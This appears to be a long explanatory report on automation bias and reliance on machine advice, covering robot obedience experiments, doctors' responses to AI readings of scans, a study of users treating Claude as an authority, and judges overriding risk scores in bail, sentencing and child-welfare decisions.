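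These people may have had better reasons to follow the robot than its record gave them. They could have used the marked exit instead, but it lay toward a smoke-filled hallway, and moving away from smoke is sensible. They also knew they were in an experiment, so some may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger, or suspected that the fire was part of the study and gone along with it.

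The robot also bore the words "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", which suggested expertise. People could reasonably think its designers had given it information about exits, even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. Researchers could test whether presumed expertise explains why people followed the robot by removing the words, or by telling participants beforehand that it knows nothing about the building's exits. If people still followed it, this explanation would be less likely.

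A later experiment suggests that people will follow a robot without being ordered to. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit after a smoke alarm. The study involved 112 people, and 95.28% of participants followed the robot. Presumed expertise or a wish for guidance explains this result at least as well as obedience does.

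### Obeying a robot experimenter

To study the effect of a machine's orders separately from the effect of its expertise, researchers need a task in which its accuracy hardly matters. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience by having an experimenter tell people to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks. Robot versions of this experiment use a harmless but very boring task instead.

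In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked people to rename hundreds of files by changing the ending "jpg" to "png". According to Discover, the experimenter was either a 27-year-old man or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, and both were called Jim. Participants already knew how to rename a file, so they gained nothing by assuming that Jim was competent.

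According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of participants obeyed a man and 46% obeyed a Nao robot. Some people argued with the robot or tried to avoid the task before they gave in. A technical report on the work, *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), limits the comparison to "our particular robot". The man wore a lab coat, while the Nao is small and has an unthreatening voice. A large industrial robot might have produced a different result.

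The experiment also doesn't show how many people would have kept going if the instructions had come on a sheet of paper. If 40% had, the robot's presence would have added very little. Volunteers may also have continued out of politeness, not wanting to spoil a study they had agreed to join. Researchers could test this by having the robot ask for the same work as a favour, without presenting the robot as the experimenter. If just as many people continued, the robot's official role would not be the reason.

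Trust in the people behind the robot is harder to rule out. According to IEEE Spectrum, participants may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something unusual, or may attribute its authority to a person. In the second case, a participant who thinks "the researchers must want this" is obeying the researchers rather than the robot.

In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) compared a robot experimenter with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants kept doing a tedious task under a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous people thought it was. They suggest that its perceived status as an authority may matter more.

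The researchers found that participants were no more likely to obey the remote-controlled robot, which suggests that they did not obey mainly because they imagined a person giving the orders. But participants could have seen both kinds of robot as acting for the same research team. An experimenter could test this by telling participants in advance that the robot's instructions are not part of the study and that they are free to ignore them.

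Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* reports on a study by Shane Saunderson in which robots were more persuasive when the researchers presented them as peers than as authority figures. A robot in charge may get someone to keep renaming files, for example, without convincing them that the work is worth doing.

### When overriding is costly

An institution can make people follow a machine that they neither admire nor obey. Suppose the pharmacist has to choose between her own dose and the program's, and exactly one of them is right. A wrong dose costs her H, in whatever mixture of guilt and trouble at work. If the wrong dose was her own, the hospital adds a penalty L because she went against the program. With a probability *p* that the program is wrong, accepting its dose costs her *pH* on average, and overriding it costs her (1 − *p*)(H + L). Overriding is therefore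 better for her only when

*p > (H + L) / (2H + L)*

With no added penalty, she should override when she thinks the program is more likely wrong than right. If the added penalty L equals H, she has to be more than 67% sure it is wrong, and if L is three times H, more than 80% sure. In the last case she would accept a dose she was 75% sure was wrong, and a record of her decisions would show reliance on the program even though she still distrusted it.

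In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked members of the US public, as potential jurors, to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk.

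These results suggest that L is real when a machine and ordinary medical practice agree. They don't show that L changes what doctors do, because the participants judged a fictional doctor and made no medical decisions. To test that, researchers would have to give doctors the same advice under different liability rules and ask what they privately believed. A doctor who thought the advice was wrong but followed it only under the stricter rule would be responding to the institution.

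Using a machine may also harm a person's reputation, which discourages them from relying on it. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* notes that doctors may worry about how patients and colleagues will see them if they appear to need help with a diagnosis. In early research, people rated doctors who used decision aids as less competent and professional than those who relied on their own judgement. More recent research has found more favourable attitudes.

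Accountability can instead reduce errors when people must answer for the quality of their decisions, whether or not they followed the machine. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the omission and commission errors that Skitka had found in her earlier flight task.

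In the pharmacist's case, this kind of accountability raises H. If H rises from 1 to 4 while L stays at 1, the certainty she needs before overriding falls from 67% to 56%. She also gains more from checking the patient's notes before deciding. This second effect may matter more, because many people who follow a wrong output have not looked at the evidence against it. If a hospital investigated errors only when staff had overridden the program, it would mostly encourage them to agree with it. Investigating all serious errors in the same way would give them more reason to check.

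### People who treat Claude as an authority

In experiments, researchers assign a label or role to the machine, but chatbot users often choose the role themselves. Sharma and colleagues looked for this behaviour, which they call authority projection, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In mild cases, a user might write "you're the expert on this". In moderate cases, the user regularly puts the AI's judgement above their own, and in severe cases, they explicitly submit to it.

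One AI model filtered out conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest for authority projection and for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations to protect users' privacy.

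Severe authority projection was rare, occurring in about 1 in 3,900 conversations by Anthropic's estimate, which would be roughly 385 in the sample. Mild cases were much more common, at about 1 in 175. Moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, at about 1 in 8,500, which is odd for a scale of increasing severity. Rating errors may partly explain this. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts a "severe" rating from the model as agreeing with a "moderate" rating from a human.

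Users most often treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser, using titles such as "Sensei" and asking for guidance on careers, relationships and other decisions. Others addressed it as an owner or master, a divine being, a parent or a partner. Some asked for permission to make everyday decisions.

Not all of these conversations show real deference. In the second most common category, users had reversed the roles and made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. The researchers acknowledge that the model flagged these by mistake. One group of supposedly severe cases also included creative role play and computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". The figure of 1 in 3,900 may therefore overstate how often people sincerely submit to Claude, although the first filter also missed some relevant conversations.

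Conversations with more authority projection generally had higher ratings for the three risks. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, those with more authority projection were also more likely to contain signs that something had gone wrong, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. Authority projection and emotional attachment had the strongest links with such signs.

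Part of the link between authority projection and the risk ratings could come from the method, because the same model rated both from the same text. A user who keeps writing "tell me what to do" gives evidence of both authority projection and handing over decisions. Distress could also contribute, if people in a crisis are more likely both to look for an authority and to do things they regret. The researchers list vulnerability as a separate factor and describe all these links as associations.

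The study also can't show whether these users relied on Claude too much, because it didn't measure how good the advice was. Following good advice from a presumed expert can be sensible. Sharma and colleagues make this point, using doctors as an example of authorities whom people appropriately trust. They also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether users later followed the advice.

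Anthropic was studying its own product, and the results may not apply to other chatbots or their users. Anthropic acknowledges, in a later description of a programme for outside researchers, that analyses published by AI companies often address the companies' own questions. An independent experiment could ask people what they would do on their own, then give them advice from Claude, which would introduce itself to some as a mentor and to others as a tool.

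### When a machine label lowers reliance

The file-renaming experiment is the clearest case of a machine having less influence than a person. Participants obeyed the robot just over half as much as they obeyed the man. They didn't need information from the robot, so its only source of authority was its role, and a small robot is not very convincing in a supervisor's role. For the doctors and teachers, however, a machine might plausibly offer useful information about an X-ray or an exercise. Doubts about AI in general did little to stop them from using a specific suggestion already on the screen.

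Presumed expertise seems to increase reliance most when a machine's apparent purpose fits the problem and people have little time to look for other evidence. The emergency robot met both conditions. The teachers had a checklist and were not in an emergency, and the AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points to their average error on harsh marks. Even when people don't presume that a machine has expertise, an institution can increase their reliance on it if they expect more trouble for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly following it.

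A label that reduces trust does not necessarily improve calibration. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* (2026) reports that labels disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in true posts about science but raised it in false ones, the opposite of what would help readers. This could happen if the label makes a true post seem less human and a false one seem more objective.

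## Experiments with doctors

In several experiments, experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than beginners, but even specialists often accepted it. In the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, many doctors misdiagnosed the cases in which the advice was wrong. Most other experiments used students and online participants, who lack doctors' years of training and so should be less able to notice a machine's mistakes.

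Researchers usually give doctors old scans or tissue images that already have a reference diagnosis. The doctors read each case first without AI and then, some weeks later, with an AI's output. The delay gives them time to forget their first answers. To see how doctors respond to mistakes, researchers either include cases that a real AI got wrong or write wrong advice themselves.

Doctors can follow an AI's wrong advice, ignore its correct advice, or fail to learn from what happens to their patients. Researchers need to test for each of these failures separately, because a doctor who ignored all of the AI's advice would score perfectly in an experiment that measured only how often doctors follow wrong advice.

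### Wrong advice and years of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

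*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers judged brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). The table shows how readers with different levels of experience did in the two experiments.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated clear: without AI | Falsely marked brain scans rated clear: with AI |
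|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the most experienced mammography readers still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop in their accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If these radiologists would have scored 65% without suggestions, for example, wrong ones lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points rather than 37. The aneurysm study included unaided readings, and false alarms made no difference to its most experienced readers. But each percentage in that study comes from only 30 readings, probably by three people.

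A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always change a patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, treats categories 1 and 2 as equivalent because both mean the finding is benign. Mistaking a 2 for a 4 is much more serious, because 4 suggests cancer.

The mammography study also used a simulated AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the study therefore measured how radiologists respond to supposed algorithmic advice, not to a product in use. In a later study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. The Milan study counted how often radiologists changed their decisions after seeing the advice, so it comes closer to measuring the advice's effect.

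### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme as they read mammograms. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the results, which appeared in July 2026.

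For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. But for 14 healthy cases in which the AI marked something, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers seem to have relied on the AI when it marked nothing, without accepting the marks it did make.

One reason may be that each mark came with a score, and the AI displayed marks that scored as little as 10 out of 100. A low score may have reassured readers about an area they already found suspicious. On one normal mammogram, the AI's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without the AI, and two did so with the AI.

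Both changes could also have occurred if the readers had become generally less willing to recall women by the second round. That would have lowered sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the AI did mark too, so those cancers can be used to check this explanation.

The eye-tracking results don't show why readers missed more cancers. In the cases where the AI missed a cancer, readers' eyes stopped on a point an average of 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and stayed there for 0.54 and 0.56 seconds respectively. Readers may have failed to look at the cancer, which these averages could hide, or they may have looked at it and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

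The same kind of AI can still help overall. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced another eye-tracking study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. That overall result includes cases the AI got right, whereas the fall from 71% to 39% concerns only cancers the AI missed.

### What a 7% rate of automation bias means

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a real AI. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

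The researchers classed an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), the AI was wrong and so was the expert, who had been right without it. The researchers report this percentage as the rate of automation bias.

The 560 estimates include some that could not have counted as automation bias, because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Relative self-reliance is a better measure of resistance to wrong advice, because it counts only cases in which the expert had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong. If there were 120 such cases, for example, the experts would have given in to wrong advice in 32% of them.

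Rosbach and colleagues point out that their 7% is close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But these rates depend on how often each system is wrong, so similar percentages don't necessarily mean doctors are equally good at resisting bad advice.

Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert might estimate 27% one day and 23% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

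Right advice corrected 29 estimates, so on this measure following the AI hurt the experts slightly more often than it helped them. Yet their average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12. Both results are possible because the first measure counts only changes that cross the 25% threshold. It leaves out a move from 90% to a correct 70%, which removes a large error, but includes a mistaken move from 27% to 23%.

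For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct judgements under this time pressure and 19 without it. The resulting estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With only 19 estimates in each group and a wide spread, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance on advice in general. The average weight of advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

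More experienced participants relied on the AI less, by 0.06 on the same scale for each step up through four levels of experience. Lower reliance alone wouldn't help them tell right advice from wrong, but the experts as a group seemed somewhat able to do so. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

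Part of this difference could arise even if the experts couldn't judge the advice at all. Someone whose first estimate is far off by chance will probably make a better one next time. If the AI's prediction was good, that better estimate will also be closer to it.

### Right advice that doctors fail to use

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues first published *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* in 2023 and revised it in August 2026. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of diseases from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

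The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

On average, the benefits and harms cancelled out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a disease was absent.

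Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine two pieces of evidence. It uses odds, so a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1. Leaving out random variation, the model is:

*log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)*

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient didn't. A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and her own reading, and takes into account that she and the AI have looked at the same X-ray. The researchers found that radiologists typically gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated its prediction as if it were independent of that reading.

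Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. The AI's prediction would multiply those odds by 4 if it were independent evidence, but the AI has responded largely to the same shadow, so its prediction should multiply them by only 1.5. The correct final odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. If she treats the AI as independent, she gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If she also gives it only half the proper weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by 2 instead of 4 and gets 8 to 1, or 89%, so she still moves too far towards the AI despite giving it too little weight.

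This may also be how an uncertain AI prediction misleads a confident radiologist. She may have already examined a faint shadow and dismissed it. If the AI's prediction of 40% is based only on the same shadow, treating it as new evidence would make her less accurate.

A low opinion of the AI probably doesn't explain the results. Before starting, the radiologists learned about its past performance and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% considered it inaccurate. Paying the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. The AI dates from 2019 and uses only the X-ray, so a newer system might help more. Doctors could still double-count evidence that both they and the AI use.

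### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Radiologists in these experiments mostly didn't find out whether they had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors saw the result of every decision immediately. In two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease, and then saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

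| | Drug works: "high sensitivity" | Drug works: "low sensitivity" | Drug useless: "high sensitivity" | Drug useless: "low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

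In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions produced evidence that seemed to support the AI. Because they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. A physician who compared only total recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. Comparing only treated patients was a better test, but a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate difference in how well the drug worked.

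The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment. Patients recovered equally often with and without the drug, and a typical physician left about 25 of the 60 untreated, enough to show that the drug had no large effect. The physicians still rated it moderately effective. In both experiments, their ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have ignored what happened to the patients they didn't treat.

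At the end of the first experiment, the physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Neither these ratings nor the physicians' general attitudes to AI predicted how often they gave the drug. Each physician gave only one rating, so the ratings don't show whether their opinion of the AI fell during the task. The second experiment didn't ask about reliability.

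The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments also do not show whether the AI label mattered, because no group saw the same classification from a human source. An earlier study by the same team found a similar effect among members of the public, although it did not describe the classification as AI-based.

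Feedback in medicine is usually slower and less complete than in this task. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, whether a patient has follow-up tests depends on the radiologist's decision. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a disease, the radiologist and the hospital may not find out for a long time.

### From test cases to hospitals

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. It was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and for 28 of the 60 cases in the study by Taib and colleagues. With 30% wrong advice, the most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study would average about 71% correct. If they responded the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would average about 80%, though complacency could make the rarer mistakes harder to catch.

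Planted errors can also occur in different kinds of cases from real ones. A real AI may fail on the same images that doctors find difficult. In the eye-tracking study, readers working alone wrongly recalled most of the healthy women whom the AI also marked. Doctors are more likely to notice an error that researchers add to an easy case.

Disease is also far more common in test sets than in screening clinics. Two-thirds of the eye-tracking cases were cancers, and Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to study how such a mix affects radiologists. Readers who expect many cancers may look harder for them, and might be less willing to accept an AI's negative result than they would be in a clinic where nearly every woman is healthy.

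No patient suffers if a doctor misreads an old scan, so participants may take less care than usual. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem for Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists were about as accurate as the ones who originally diagnosed the patients. The small number of participants in other studies is harder to overcome. The aneurysm study collected 360 readings from only nine people, so one unusual reader could change the result for everyone with the same level of experience.

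*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of the cases where it reported a clot and in 97% of those where it didn't. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year only 12%.

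The radiologists may have learned that the AI's alarms were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Researchers would need to know which of the reported clots were real to distinguish these explanations. Patient mortality did not change, but errors could have delayed treatment without causing death. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's reported clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some radiologists must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

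The hospital system introduced the AI in stages rather than at random, so other changes during the same period could have affected the results. A randomised trial would avoid this problem by assigning patients or clinics to AI by chance. To measure doctors' reliance on the AI as well as patients' health, researchers would have to record the doctor's opinion before the AI's output appeared, at least for a sample of cases, and follow patients long enough to find out whether the doctor or the AI was right.

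Regular use of AI might also weaken doctors' skills. A radiologist who looks less closely wherever the AI marks nothing gets less practice at finding cancers without help. Researchers can test for this by measuring the same doctors' unaided performance before and after months of use, and comparing any change with that of similar doctors who haven't used the AI. The reader studies can't detect this loss, because they measure unaided performance only over a short period. A hospital that always leaves its AI switched on might not notice the loss until the system fails.

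## When professionals override automated decisions at work

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could count how often radiologists rejected the clots an AI reported, but not how often the radiologists were right. Most workplace records have this gap. They cover thousands of real decisions by people whose mistakes have consequences, and they show how often and in which cases those people override a system. But they often lack the outcomes needed to tell whether the overrides help.

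### Outcomes that nobody sees

In many US courts, a bail judge sees a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether a defendant should go home or wait for trial in jail. If she overrides the recommendation by releasing him, the court learns whether he returns for his hearing and whether the police arrest him again, but if she overrides it by detaining him, nobody learns what he would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which cases can be labeled as good or bad outcomes.

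Suppose a judge detains 100 people whom the algorithm would have released. If 40 of them would have missed court or committed a crime, she identified risk better than the algorithm. If only five would have, she jailed 95 people who would have done neither. The records look the same in both cases. Researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released, but the judge may have detained these 100 because of something that isn't in the data.

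Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show that the records alone are little help in comparing judges with the algorithm. They first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, then that every one would have behaved badly. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

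Random assignment of cases narrows this range. When a court assigns judges by rota, they all see similar defendants on average, but some release more of them than others. Suppose an algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. One judge releases 80% of this low-score group, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. A second releases 90% of the group, with 13% misconduct, and a third releases 95%, with 13.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the whole group were released, including the people some judges detained.

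The researchers can then compare any judge with the algorithm:

*effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate*

If a fourth judge also releases 80% of her defendants but picks them herself, and 16% of them commit misconduct, her discretion has added two percentage points. The comparison keeps the release rate the same because a strict judge could otherwise look skilled just by releasing fewer people.

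Random assignment solves only part of the problem, because it can't show what any particular detained defendant would have done if released. Estimating what would happen if everyone in the low-score group were released also means extrapolating beyond the judges' actual release rates. The method is most reliable when some judges release nearly everyone in that group, which keeps the extrapolation short. It also requires a single measurable goal, which many decisions other than bail lack.

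### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, which 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. A report gave them two risk scores from 1 to 6, the recommendation, and details that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charge. Judges generally decided based on this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

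The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges released the defendant in 54% of them. When it recommended release, they detained the defendant in 12% of cases. Because release recommendations were far more common, slightly more than half of all overrides were detentions, whose results nobody could observe. The judges paid attention to the algorithm, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

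On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The result held up well under other assumptions. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The version published in a journal in 2025 has the same headline figure.

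They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 97%. But other figures also suggest that the judges chose poorly overall. Misconduct among the defendants they released was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct. Moving the 14.7% estimate up or down by its standard error of one point gives a range of about 3% to 15%. Even at 15%, the people judges detained would have been no riskier than those they released.

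### What sets the better judges apart

Some judges were consistently better than others. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse in the earlier half of their cases was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half, which luck alone wouldn't produce.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. Years of experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree didn't predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

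The judges Angelova and colleagues call low-skill were more likely than the others to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither strongly predicts misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and money.

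The researchers labelled a judge "high-skill" if the judge's estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This is a generous standard, since a judge who was 80% likely to do worse would still qualify. Some members of the group may therefore be no better than the algorithm.

High-skill judges may not only predict misconduct better but also prevent more of it through the conditions they set. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. Ordering drug treatment may prevent misconduct even if the judge is no better at foreseeing it. If so, teaching other judges to read the report differently would bring only part of the benefit, and a court could gain more by offering treatment to people the algorithm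 would release anyway.

### When the judge wants something else

When sentencing, a judge may consider blame, mercy and the chance of rehabilitation as well as an algorithm's predictions. She might therefore agree with every prediction and still have reasons to override the algorithm.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied such overrides in Virginia. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who were facing jail or prison. The state set the cutoff to identify the lowest-risk quarter, and recommended probation or a shorter jail term for them. Stevenson and Doleac measured the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less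 likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Judges still ignored the recommendation in more than half of the cases where it applied. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence. Young people reoffend more, so these overrides were bad if judged only on accuracy. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime.

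Stevenson and Doleac also built their own risk score to test whether judges were correcting the official one. If judges had better information about risk, their departures from the official score should have tended to agree with the new score, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this. The judges could still have known things that neither score used, such as how a defendant behaved in court.

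Economists had expected large gains from such tools. One simulation of bail decisions suggested that following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. In Virginia, the score didn't change the overall rate of imprisonment for the nonviolent offenders, and the researchers found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young people and partly because reoffending is hard to predict. Even a good model accounted for less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. Whether the overrides helped therefore depends on a value judgment about how much weight courts should give each of these effects.

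### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers see whether workers could recognize bad scores. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the chance that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for risk of removal is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

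For some time, the system wrongly read some entries in the families' records as zero and so displayed the wrong score for some calls. Some families were mistakenly given or spared the near-automatic investigation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval. For example, if two calls both showed a score of 19 but the second should have been 12, workers would be less likely to send investigators to the second family. Their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't just ignoring it.

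The workers had good independent evidence, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the families' records themselves. Skitka's students also had good evidence and still made many commission errors, but they were novices who also had to hold a joystick steady, whereas the call workers' job was to weigh the evidence about one family.

However, the recalculated score is only what the tool would have estimated, not what happened to the child. The study shows that workers leaned towards a better estimate that they couldn't see, but not that they kept more children safe. Some mismatches also arose because the adults' roles in a case changed after the call, so the recalculated score may reflect facts that came to light later. Most of the errors were small, so the results don't show how well workers would cope with a tool that was badly wrong about many families.

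People may also catch errors in one direction more often than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

### Shops, warehouses and hospitals

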